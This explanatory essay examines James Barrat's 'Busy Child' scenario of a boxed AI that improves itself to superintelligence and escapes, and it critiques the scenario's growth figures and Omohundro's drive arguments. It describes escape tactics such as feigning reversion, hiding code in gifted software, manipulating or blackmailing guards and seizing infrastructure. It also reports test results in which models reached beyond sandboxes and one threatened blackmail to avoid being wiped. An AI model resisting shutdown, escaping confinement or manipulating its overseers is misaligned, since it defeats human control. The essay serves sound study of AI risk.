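# The Busy Child: the opening scenario of James Barrat's Our Final Invention

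## The story and the book it opens

The Busy Child is the fictional artificial intelligence (AI) whose story opens James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book about the dangers of advanced AI. It runs on one supercomputer, rewrites its own program, and within two days becomes a thousand times more intelligent than any human. Its makers have cut it off from every network, and it looks for a way out. Barrat uses the story to introduce his claims that an AI able to improve itself would very quickly surpass human intelligence by far, and that the people guarding it could not contain it.

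### Barrat and the book

Barrat is an American documentary filmmaker who had spent some twenty years making films for National Geographic, the BBC and other broadcasters when the book came out. In Smithsonian magazine's interview about the book, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he traced his interest in AI to 2000, when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Arthur C. Clarke for a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose novel Clarke wrote. Kurzweil looked forward to reprogrammed cells and brains boosted by implants, and Brooks expected robots to be allies. But Clarke, by Barrat's account in Science Book a Day (2013), thought it "just a matter of time before machines dominate mankind". Introducing his own interview with Barrat, *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (2013), the podcaster Nikola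 Danaylov credits the Clarke interview with turning Barrat's view of AI around entirely.

Barrat recalled in WXXI News' *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026) that the book he began around 2009 or 2010 was closer to a celebration than a warning. It was about the Internet as a giant brain with its own intelligence. He lost his enthusiasm when he noticed that AI experts would lecture cheerfully for most of an hour and mention only in the last five minutes that the technology might destroy everyone. He remembered calling this "the five minute problem" in the book, although its second chapter is titled "The two-minute problem". He also said that most of the book's ideas came from other people, and named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the danger since 2000, and Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI is the basis for the Busy Child's motives.

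Barrat's thesis, as he put it to Smithsonian magazine, is that scientists will this century build machines that match and then surpass human intelligence, and that the machines will take control unless people first develop a science for understanding them. Asked what was new in his thinking, he made the more modest point that people will also misuse AI well before it reaches human level. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he explains that he wrote for a wide audience with no technical background, and chose a book because a good discussion of AI holds too much information for a film. The first chapter still opens the way a filmmaker might, with a scene before any explanation.

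In the story of the Busy Child, an AI rises from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches human intelligence across a broad range of tasks, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is more intelligent than any human. It does this through recursive self-improvement, meaning that it improves its own design and each improvement helps it make the next. The statistician I. J. Good called the runaway growth that might result an intelligence explosion. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book's later chapter on Good, Barrat allows that an intelligence explosion could also happen if the machine built smarter machines instead of improving itself. The Busy Child's rise is a hard takeoff, which means that it happens within hours or days, too fast for people to respond. It happens while the AI is boxed, or kept on an isolated computer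 so that it can affect the world only through the people who talk to it.

### What happens in chapter one

The AI is already at work when the chapter begins. Its supercomputer runs at 36.8 petaflops, or 36.8 million billion operations a second, which Barrat describes as about twice the speed of a human brain. That implies a brain speed of about 1.8 × 10^16 operations a second. Nobody knows the real figure nearly that precisely, and Barrat's is as defensible as many others. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities, and they range from 10^12 to 10^28 operations a second.

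The program is rewriting the part of its own instructions that governs learning, problem solving and decision making. It also corrects its errors and measures itself against a catalogue of IQ tests. Each rewrite takes minutes and raises the program's intelligence by 3 percent, and the gains compound.

Barrat then explains that the scientists had connected the Busy Child to the Internet during its development, and that it had taken in exabytes of data on world affairs, mathematics, the arts and the sciences (an exabyte is a billion billion characters). They disconnected it only when they expected an intelligence explosion, leaving no cable or wireless link to any other machine. The AI therefore already has this knowledge when it is isolated, and Barrat later has it draw on the history of social engineering, the craft of manipulating people into doing what they normally would not.

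The scientists are delighted when a terminal shows the program passing human-level intelligence. The program becomes ten times as intelligent as a human, then a hundred times, and after two days it is a thousand times as intelligent, "and still improving".

The makers may now wonder about friendliness, the book's term for designing an AI to care about human welfare. They had not thought it necessary when the program was only as intelligent as a cockroach, a rat or an infant, because it seemed harmless. Barrat thinks they are too late, because a superintelligent machine would probably not let anyone change its code unless it was certain the change would bring it closer to its goals. If the AI lacked friendliness, it would have to add it itself, which he thinks is unlikely.

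The AI then plans its escape. Citing unnamed "AI theorists", Barrat says it wants energy and other resources, wants to keep improving, and above all wants not to be switched off. It could copy itself into a team of superintelligences that play out hundreds of rounds of escape against one another. They might settle on extreme friendliness, or on threats. The AI might play dead, or pretend to have reverted to ordinary AI, hoping its puzzled makers would connect it to a network or a laptop to run diagnostics. It could prepare worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) to help it from outside, or hide its own compressed and encrypted code in a gift of software. It faces a small group of stubborn people whose one rule is never to connect the machine to any network.

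Once out, the AI might hide copies of itself in cloud servers and networks of hijacked computers. It might then take over electricity, communications, fuel and water systems by exploiting their online weaknesses, and blackmail humanity into supplying it with goods, factories or robot bodies. Barrat thinks it more likely that superintelligent machines would master technologies that humans have barely begun to explore. His example is the nano assembler, a hypothetical microscopic machine that rearranges matter and builds copies of itself. The AI persuades people to make the first ones by promising abundant food. The assemblers multiply and start turning all material into "programmable matter", which the AI can make into processors or spaceships. Their waste heat burns up the biosphere. Any of the 6.9 billion humans not already taken apart by the assemblers burn or suffocate, along with every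 other living thing.

The arithmetic in this last part contains a slip. Barrat has each replication take a minute and a half and arrives at more than 68 billion replicators after ten hours. That total matches a slower replicator described by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, in a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler's replicator takes a thousand seconds to copy itself, so ten hours allows thirty-six doublings, which produce 68.7 billion replicators. At Barrat's pace, thirty-six doublings would take 54 minutes. The error doesn't affect the plot, because the humans lose at either speed, but it is a reason not to read the chapter's figures as forecasts.

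### The prison guarded by mice

Between the passages on the makers' second thoughts and the escape plans, Barrat puts the reader in the machine's position by describing a person who wakes up in a prison guarded by talking mice. The prisoner could first offer them a recipe for the world's best cheese torte and the blueprint of a molecular assembler that turns their garbage into more cheese, and then money, long life and better brains. To the cleverest mice, who already lose sleep over nanotechnology and genetic engineering, the prisoner might suggest that such technologies are safer in the prisoner's hands than in theirs.

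The analogy makes a gap in intelligence easy to feel, because every reader is confident of outwitting a mouse. It also makes wanting to escape seem natural, because anyone would want to get out of such a place. The first effect is fair enough, but the second is more doubtful, since a human prisoner has a human dislike of prison and a reader has no right to assume the same of a program. Barrat partly concedes this a few paragraphs later. He remarks that we have been bargaining with the ASI as we would with a person, and that this puts us at a huge disadvantage, because no human has ever bargained with a superintelligence or with anything nonbiological. The analogy can help a reader see what an escape might look like, but the case that the AI would want to escape has to come from the argument about drives.

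The mouse nation has a rival in the cat nation, which is no doubt building an ASI of its own. The prisoner can therefore offer the mice protection from whatever the cats invent, which may be harder to refuse than cheese. Barrat uses this offer to introduce an arms race. He writes that the first AI able to improve itself has already won, so a guard who keeps the prisoner locked up has to worry that a rival has let its own AI out. He then makes the same point with nation X and nation Y. Even if they had a treaty against building ASI, it would do little to help nation X judge whether its own machine was telling the truth. The contest in the parable is between states, which may reflect what Barrat expected at the time. He told WXXI News in 2026 that what he "got really wrong" was supposing that a government body such as the National Security Agency would reach AGI before any private company.

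### Two gaps in the plot

Barrat never says what the Busy Child is for, only that it will go to great lengths to fulfil "whatever goals it's programmed to fulfill". The reader sees it only improve itself and take IQ tests. He did give examples to Smithsonian magazine, though, saying that a self-improving machine might pursue goals such as space exploration, playing chess or picking stocks. He probably left the goal out of the chapter deliberately, since Omohundro's drives are supposed to follow from almost any goal, and naming a goal would invite the reply that the programmers should simply choose a better one. But without a stated goal, a reader cannot ask how much programmable matter would be enough for the AI.

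Barrat doesn't show the escape either. After a long build-up of war games, tricks and stubborn guards, he asks whether winning a war of brains would really free the AI. He answers that the humans would have a chance in a Hollywood film, but that everywhere else the ASI team "would mop the floor with" them, and he adds that the humans need to lose only once. The next stage begins "But say an ASI escapes", and two paragraphs later the AI has already "gained the compliance of its human guards". No scene shows a guard giving way, and Barrat never says which trick worked. To support his answer, he cites two grandmasters who said that playing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was like a wall coming at you. But a chess player has to answer every move, while a guard with only one rule to follow can do nothing. Without an escape scene, the scenario leaves open whether doing nothing would be enough.

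### From story to argument

After the story ends with the destruction of the biosphere, Barrat explains why he told it. He wrote the book to warn that AI could drive mankind to extinction, and to show that this outcome is "not just possible, but likely" unless people begin preparing very carefully now. His claim is conditional, and he does not say that the assemblers are inevitable.

He turns next to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human motives into things that lack them. He calls it a fallacy to conclude that a superintelligent AI will hate us, as film computers tend to, and notes that a hurricane is not trying to kill anyone either. Expecting love or gratitude from a machine is equally irrational, he says, unless somebody has programmed it in. He worries instead about indifference, and brings back the mice in a new role, as field mice whose dens farmers plough up without consulting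 or hating them. This is the most careful reasoning in the chapter, but it is hard to reconcile with some of what comes before. Barrat concludes that an ASI could harm us without intending to, yet he had introduced the destruction of humanity by asking what an ASI might devise "with the intention to harm us".

While discussing whether an ASI's promises deserve trust, Barrat writes that any behavior we can imagine for it is potentially as true as any other. If that were his whole view, he could not call extinction, or any other outcome, likely. He needs at least some of the machine's behavior to be predictable, and the drives are meant to make it so.

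Barrat also considers whether rules would help, using the best-known ones, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. These forbid a robot to harm a human, require it to obey orders, and let it protect itself where the first two laws permit. Barrat says they never work, and he retells "Runaround", in which a robot caught between obedience and self-protection walks in circles until the engineers risk their lives to fetch it. (He puts the story on Mars; Asimov set it on Mercury.) A failure in fiction proves little, as Barrat more or less admits when he notes that Asimov was generating plots. His better objections are that "injure", "human" and "robot" are too vague to serve as instructions, and that a robot could obey all three laws and still kill someone out of ignorance. For example, it might follow an order to put dimethylmercury in a man's shampoo if it didn't know that the chemical is a neurotoxin.

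The caution about fiction also applies to the Busy Child, in which Barrat mixes claims with invented illustrations. He claims in his own voice that ASI will follow "shortly" after AGI, but the two days and the 3 percent belong to the story, and he gives no derivation for either. He also claims that an ASI would want resources and would resist being turned off, that it would defeat its human guards, and that it could destroy humanity without malice. The tricks are examples, nearly all introduced with "could" or "might", and his case does not depend on any one of them working. The nano assemblers are also examples, though he gives them a lot of space. When a listener to the 2026 broadcast asked how exactly AI would end the human race, Barrat began with a collapse of the electrical grid and the loss of refrigeration, went on to the nanobots from his book, and later added psychological manipulation.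 He admitted that some of this sounded like science fiction and called it "101 ways to take over the planet".

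## How fast the Busy Child grows

Barrat does not derive the Busy Child's two-day rise, but he credits the idea behind it to I. J. Good, who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War and later taught statistics at Virginia Tech. Good made his argument in one paragraph and did not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, so Barrat had to supply both for his story.

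### Good's argument and his change of mind

Barrat quotes the argument from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people and could design machines better than itself. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He says the first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote the passage almost always leave out this proviso. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) ends its quotation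 just before it.

Good's reasoning makes it plausible that such a machine could design a better one, but when he writes "unquestionably" he skips over how much better it would be and how soon it would come. He did think the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines would be short. In another passage Barrat quotes, he calls it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

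Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat discovered that Good later took this back. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biography, which nobody read out at the ceremony. His assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy after Good's death. In it, Good writes in the third person that he now suspects "survival" should read "extinction". He thinks international competition will make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compares people to lemmings.

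Barrat calls this a U-turn, but Good had seen the danger from the start. Before his famous paper, he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that an "explosion" of machine design might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1998 he had changed his mind about which outcome to expect, because of rivalry between nations. The note contains no new argument about how fast machines would improve.

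### What a constant 3 percent does

Barrat's own figures for the Busy Child fit together well. If each rewrite multiplies intelligence by 1.03, a thousandfold gain takes ln 1000 / ln 1.03 rewrites, or about 234. Spread over two days, that is one rewrite every 12 minutes, which agrees with Barrat's statement that each takes "just minutes". Intelligence doubles about every 4.8 hours. (This counts the two days from the moment the program reaches human level. If they include an earlier stretch below it, the rewrites have to come faster.)

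The result depends almost entirely on each gain staying at 3 percent. If each gain is instead 1 percent smaller than the one before, the program improves by 3 percent, then 2.97 percent, then 2.94 percent. After two days it is about fifteen times as intelligent as when it started, and it never reaches twenty times, however long it continues. If each gain is 1 percent larger than the last, the program passes a thousand times its starting intelligence in about 25 hours. The chapter gives no reason to prefer any of these assumptions over the others, and a programmer watching the first few rewrites could hardly tell them apart.

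Slower rewrites matter much less. If the gain stays at 3 percent but each rewrite takes 1 percent longer than the last, the thousandfold gain arrives after eight days instead of two, which most people would still call a hard takeoff.

Yudkowsky quotes a general form of this assumption, the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis." It holds that, within some class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. A Busy Child that is 3 percent more intelligent can then write a successor that is 3 percent more intelligent again. One reason to doubt the thesis is that the easiest improvements tend to come first, but a more intelligent programmer can also find improvements that the previous one missed. The scenario works only if this added ability keeps pace with the growing difficulty through all 234 rewrites.

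### A thousand times what?

The program measures its progress with IQ tests, but "a thousand times more intelligent" has no meaning on an IQ scale. An IQ score ranks a person within a population. Testers set the average at 100 and scale the scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Someone who scores 140 has done better than all but about four people in a thousand, but this doesn't mean they are 40 percent more intelligent than average. With some eight billion people alive, the highest rank corresponds to a score of roughly 195, and there is nobody to compare a higher score with. Also, once a program answers every question correctly, the test can't measure any further improvement.

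Newer tests made for AI have a similar weakness. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a higher benchmark score is a fair sign that one model is better than another, but doesn't show how many times better, and that a small increase in score could reflect a huge increase in ability or a trivial one.

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring work instead of intelligence. *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that a Google DeepMind paper led by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter sets the threshold for ASI at what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. On such a measure, "a thousand times" could mean doing the work of a thousand people, and a company could get that by running a thousand copies of a human-level program. The paper describes a route to superintelligence in which no single model ever exceeds human level.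 A thousand copies that multiply tenfold each year become a hundred million after five years. But the Busy Child has only one computer, and this route needs many new ones.

Without a unit for measuring intelligence, the 3 percent figure means only that the program keeps getting better. This doesn't rule out a machine far more capable than people. Chess programs, for example, passed every human player long ago, and that is clear without knowing how many times better they are.

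### The speed of thought

Barrat also writes that the Busy Child solves problems "billions, even trillions of times faster than a human", so that a minute of its thinking equals many human lifetimes. At a billion times human speed, one minute would contain about 1,900 years of thought. By Barrat's own figure, the supercomputer it runs on is only about twice as fast as a brain. To think a billion times faster than a human, the program would have to use each operation 500 million times as efficiently as the brain does.

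A different estimate of the brain's speed does not close the gap. With AI Impacts' lowest published figure, 10^12 operations a second, the supercomputer would be about 37,000 times as fast as a brain, and software would still have to make it about 27,000 times faster. Barrat then divides the machine among "a thousand war-gaming ASIs". By his figure, each copy would run at a five-hundredth of a brain's speed unless the copies took turns. He may have been thinking of arithmetic, which computers do billions of times faster than people. But in the story the machine must have the same advantage in working out how to manipulate the guards, which is a much larger claim.

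The Busy Child's computer runs at 36.8 petaflops, which was very fast for 2013 but is now ordinary. The world's fastest supercomputer that year, China's Tianhe-2, ran at 33.9 petaflops. Japan's Fugaku reached 415.5 in 2020, according to TechRadar's *I confess, I'm scared of the next generation of supercomputers*, and El Capitan in California passed 1,700 in 2024. Supercomputer rankings use high-precision arithmetic, but AI programs can use lower precision. At that lower precision, a single Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, performs close to one petaflop, so about forty of them match the Busy Child's computer in theory.

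Many companies therefore own more computing power than Barrat thought necessary, and none has seen a program become a thousand times more intelligent in two days. This is good evidence that hardware on that scale is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence against the story as a whole, because the story also assumes a program that can improve itself. Better hardware would make such a program more dangerous.

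### The replicators

The nano assemblers at the end of the chapter multiply in the same way. Barrat's mismatched figures for them probably go back to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the source of the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler gives the time per copy as a thousand seconds, or "a bit over fifteen minutes". Compute!, a home-computing magazine, repeated the figures in 1987 with about 15 minutes per copy. Barrat's minute and a half is a tenth of that, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point.

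Taken literally, Barrat's copying time would allow 400 doublings in ten hours and yield about 10^120 replicators, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Replicators of the size Drexler assumed, a billion atoms each, would outweigh the Earth after about three and a half hours. Barrat puts this point near the end of two days, which again fits the slower copying. The total of 68 billion replicators would weigh little more than a milligram if each were the size Drexler assumed.

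The slip matters less than a weakness in the calculation that Barrat borrowed. Doubling continues only as long as raw materials and energy last. Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, and he pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before the replicators weighed very much. The AI's 3 percent improvements might similarly stop if it ran out of good ideas for improving itself.

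### Hard takeoff and its critics

Yudkowsky treats that question as the central one. He asks what return, in added intelligence, an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, and k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of an explosion therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as the return from it. Barrat's story assumes a short cycle and a return that never falls.

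Yudkowsky's case for high returns begins with evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the previous big step, so greater intelligence does not seem to become exponentially harder to produce. He adds that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so it should grow much faster than anything in human history. In his illustration, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals much more hardware. It then learns to predict protein structures and sends DNA sequences by email to laboratories, which send back the materials for its first molecular machines.

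Even this is less extreme than Barrat's story. Some of those laboratories take 72 hours to deliver, a day longer than the Busy Child's entire rise. The Busy Child also cannot acquire hardware, because its makers have disconnected it, so all of its growth has to come from better software on one machine. The evolutionary evidence suggests that evolution did not run into steeply rising difficulty on the way to human intelligence, but it is little help in estimating how hard the next thousandfold increase would be.

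Yudkowsky also sets out the pessimistic case. In many computer science problems, each equal step in performance requires several times as much computing as the one before. If an AI's self-improvement followed this pattern, it would soon stall even if the AI reinvested its gains, much like the Busy Child with shrinking gains.

The economist Robin Hanson has been his best-known opponent. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter on a blog in late 2008, and Yudkowsky later summarized what he took to be Hanson's view, warning that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, progress comes from a whole economy of people and firms who build on one another's work. One AI would contribute only a small part of the total, so its improvements to itself would make little difference. Hanson still expects rapid change, and has predicted that AI could make the world economy double in somewhere between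 a month and a year. Even a doubling every month would be about 150 times slower than the Busy Child's.

Hanson's objection is especially strong against an AI on an isolated computer. The Busy Child read what humanity had written before its makers disconnected it from the internet, but after that it has to discover everything alone. Yudkowsky can reply that a single AI, once intelligent enough, might be worth more than the rest of the research world. That may be so, but it would first have to become that intelligent, which is what the two men disagree about.

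A newer objection, from Luuk (2026) in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, is that intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test but does not shorten the test. Luuk, who works in drug research at Pfizer, points out that a new drug takes days or weeks to synthesize and years to test in clinical trials, however brilliant the idea.

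He models this with simulated researchers who search for useful ideas among many useless ones. A researcher of intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas is useful, the chance of choosing a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. As useful ideas become rarer, one researcher's advantage over another approaches the ratio of their β values, so a superintelligent researcher with β = 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as an ordinary one with β = 0.1. In the simulations, the superintelligent researcher was from 1.8 times as fast, where useful ideas were plentiful, to 8.9 times as fast, in a physical science with many useless ones. Even a researcher who always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time in the physical science, compared with 9.4 in a digital field where tests were a hundred times quicker.

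The ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. Nobody in the model can invent a cheaper test, run many tests at once or think of an idea that is not already on the list, though a superintelligence would probably be good at all three. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems. Even without the simulation, the need to wait for experiments is a reason to doubt the nano assemblers, which the AI would have to get working in the physical world.

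The objection counts much less against the two days of growth, because Luuk accepts that trial and error can run at computer speed in purely digital fields. A program that rewrites its own code and then takes an IQ test is working in such a field. The objection would apply if the tests were slow. Real AI developers often train a model for a long time before they know whether a change has helped, whereas Barrat's program gets its answer within minutes.

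### AI research by AI in 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors. The best-known figure comes from Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It doesn't measure how fast the research goes.

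METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how fast AI capabilities were advancing at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that they were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

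The finding on diminishing returns is the best real evidence for Barrat's constant 3 percent, but it covers only a short stretch of the growth curve. Early progress can look much the same whether or not there is a limit to growth. A Busy Child with steady gains would need 24 rewrites to double its intelligence for the first time, while the one whose gains shrink, and which never reaches 20 times its starting intelligence, would need 27.

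Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but as only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion would require feedback strong enough to keep accelerating progress with a fixed amount of computing power, which is the Busy Child's situation. Davidson divides this feedback into stages. Better models have supplied much more research labor than he expected, and research effort has produced somewhat more progress. He is less sure that extra labor can keep replacing extra computing power. He thinks a twofold speed-up refutes the most pessimistic views about this, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

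In an interview on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI that helps researchers design, train and debug new models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of saying the process runs on its own. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but a faster release schedule need not mean faster progress in ability.

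Outside the AI companies, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tracked the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. On METR's mostly software tasks, this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and it had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The Busy Child's doubling time is about 550 times shorter, but the comparison is rough because task length and intelligence are different quantities. The models did worse where success was harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The Busy Child doesn't face this difficulty because its IQ tests have known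 answers.

The process in 2026 is closer to Good's version than to Barrat's. Good imagined machines that design better machines, and today's models help to build their successors, though people still choose much of the work and the experiments run on large numbers of chips. The scientists in Barrat's story have two days, but the real acceleration has taken months to show up, and the companies' researchers have had time to measure it, argue about it and change their plans.

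## Why it wants out and whether the box could hold it

A machine that took ten years to outgrow its makers, instead of two days, might still want to leave its box and might still manage it. Barrat's case for this is scattered through the story, and it comes down to seven claims:

1. The AI has a goal.
2. Surviving, gaining resources and improving itself would help it reach almost any goal.
3. Confinement limits all three, so the AI has a reason to get out.
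4. It would resist anyone who tried to rewrite its goal.
5. Its makers have to communicate with it to gain anything from it.
6. A far better strategist than its guards will find something that moves them.
7. The guards need to fail only once.

Barrat took his claims about what the AI would want from Steve Omohundro. His claims about the guards, which other writers had made before him, are harder to test.

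### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he gave the example of a robot with a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes, that rewards only winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot always picks the action with the highest expected score.

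The robot can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its formula counts against murder. More computing power would help it search for moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to redesign itself, because improving its search algorithm would take effort once and help in every later game. If someone tried to make it play checkers as well, it would resist, because its present formula ranks a future with less chess lower.

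None of this requires the robot to fear death or feel greed. Barrat writes that the drives appear once an AI "is self-aware", but Omohundro's reasoning requires only that the robot can foresee that it won't be able to play chess if someone unplugs it.

The drives don't lead to escape quite as directly as Barrat suggests, because trying to escape is dangerous. Suppose the AI could achieve a fraction s of what it could achieve outside by staying in the box, and would lose everything if its makers caught it leaving. It should then try to escape only if its chance of success is greater than s. If it expects its makers to switch it off soon, s is near zero and it should try even when it will probably fail, but if it can do most of what it wants from inside, it should stay there.

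Barrat also thinks the AI would almost certainly refuse to let its makers add friendliness. Omohundro, though, writes that a system may accept a change to its goals if the alternative is worse for those goals. He gives the example of defeated military systems that would rather keep some of their original goals than face destruction. The Busy Child is in much the same position as long as its makers can switch it off. They could offer it a choice between friendliness and being switched off, but would then have to find out whether it had really changed or was only pretending.

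### Marcus's objection

In a 2013 review, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that Barrat had made a strong case for being at least a little worried. But he objected that Barrat glibly presumes that a robot intelligent enough to play chess might also want to build a spaceship. Most machines that could play good chess, such as Deep Blue, "haven't shown the slightest interest in acquiring resources", he wrote. Marcus conceded that machines' goals could change as they get smarter, and that once they can reprogram themselves, nobody can simply dismiss the risk.

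Deep Blue is weaker evidence than it looks, because it searched only over chess moves and could not have considered robbing a bank. It had no representation of its power supply or of IBM's staff, so it could not have worked out that anyone might unplug it. Marcus's example does show that having a goal is not enough to produce the drives. The system also has to know a good deal about the world and be able to act in it. His concession is also slightly inaccurate, since Omohundro's robot never changes its goal and only finds more ways to serve it.

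AI agents in 2026 know about the world and act in it, and some of them reach for things they should not have. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models routine tasks inside sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks a program can reach. They deliberately weakened the sandboxes and left something outside that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Because the scenarios were designed to be tempting, we can infer little from this rate about ordinary use, but the behaviour is recognisably Omohundro's resource drive on a small scale.

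There is also some evidence of self-protection. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* describes an experiment in which the model Claude Opus 4 learned that its servers would be wiped at five o'clock and found planted emails about an executive's affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the wipe. The testers had supplied both the danger and the blackmail material, and the model may have been following a familiar plot from the many thrillers in its training data, but it still made the threat.

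Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from Utrecht University, summarizes Omohundro as claiming that for a goal-seeking system the end always justifies the means. That summary fits the chess robot, whose formula scores only chess. But Omohundro defines drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and he recommends building systems with cooperative goals that would contradict them. Designers seem to have had some success with this. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new model used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, against 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Its outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other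 recent models, so some of the improvement may be limited to tests.

### Goals with limits

Omohundro's robot would always have more games to win. A robot built to win one game and then stop would have no reason to rob a bank, or to resist being unplugged after the game. It might still not be entirely safe. If it is only 99.9 percent sure that it has won, it can always gain a little by checking again, and more checking takes more computing. The designers would have to limit its effort as well as its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions odder exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources or be as unintelligent as possible.

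Barrat can leave the Busy Child's goal unstated only if most goals that people would give an AI are open-ended. Making money and curing diseases plausibly are, and answering a particular question by Friday less plausibly so. A limited goal also weakens the motive to escape, because an AI that can finish its job inside the box has an s close to 1.

### Predicting a superintelligence

Barrat needs the drives to be predictable, but he also writes that any behavior we can imagine for an ASI is potentially as true as any other. He can keep most of both ideas by separating what the AI wants from how it will get it. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but can be very confident about who will win. Barrat's wording shortly afterward is consistent with this distinction, since he doubts only that scientists could "precisely determine" an ASI's behavior.

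Barrat has to give up his claim that it may be equally true that the ASI can and cannot be trusted. If the drives are real, it will tell the truth when the truth serves its goal and lie when a lie serves it better, so the guards can't rely on what it says. The beginner's confidence also depends on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win, and what counts as winning. For the Busy Child, Barrat has to assume a stable goal, which he doesn't name, and a design in which nothing counteracts the drives. The two positions are therefore compatible only for a machine about which we already know quite a lot.

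The unpredictability of the AI's methods supports Barrat's argument that the box might not hold it. If the guards could list every trick in advance, they could prepare for each one.

### What might move a guard

Barrat has the AI rank all its strategies and use them as quickly as it can without alarming people into unplugging it. Some of his examples suit a sealed machine better than others.

A gift from the machine, such as a recipe or a design, requires the least from the guards. They built the machine to get useful things from it, and a rule against connecting it to a network does not forbid accepting them. The gift could then do harm outside the box without anyone having broken the rule. A promise is weaker, because a guard can ask the machine to deliver first.

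Threats are even weaker while the machine is still in the box. Claude Opus 4 could threaten the executive because it had, or believed it had, an email account. A machine that can communicate only with its guards has to convince them that it will get out anyway and remember who refused to release it.

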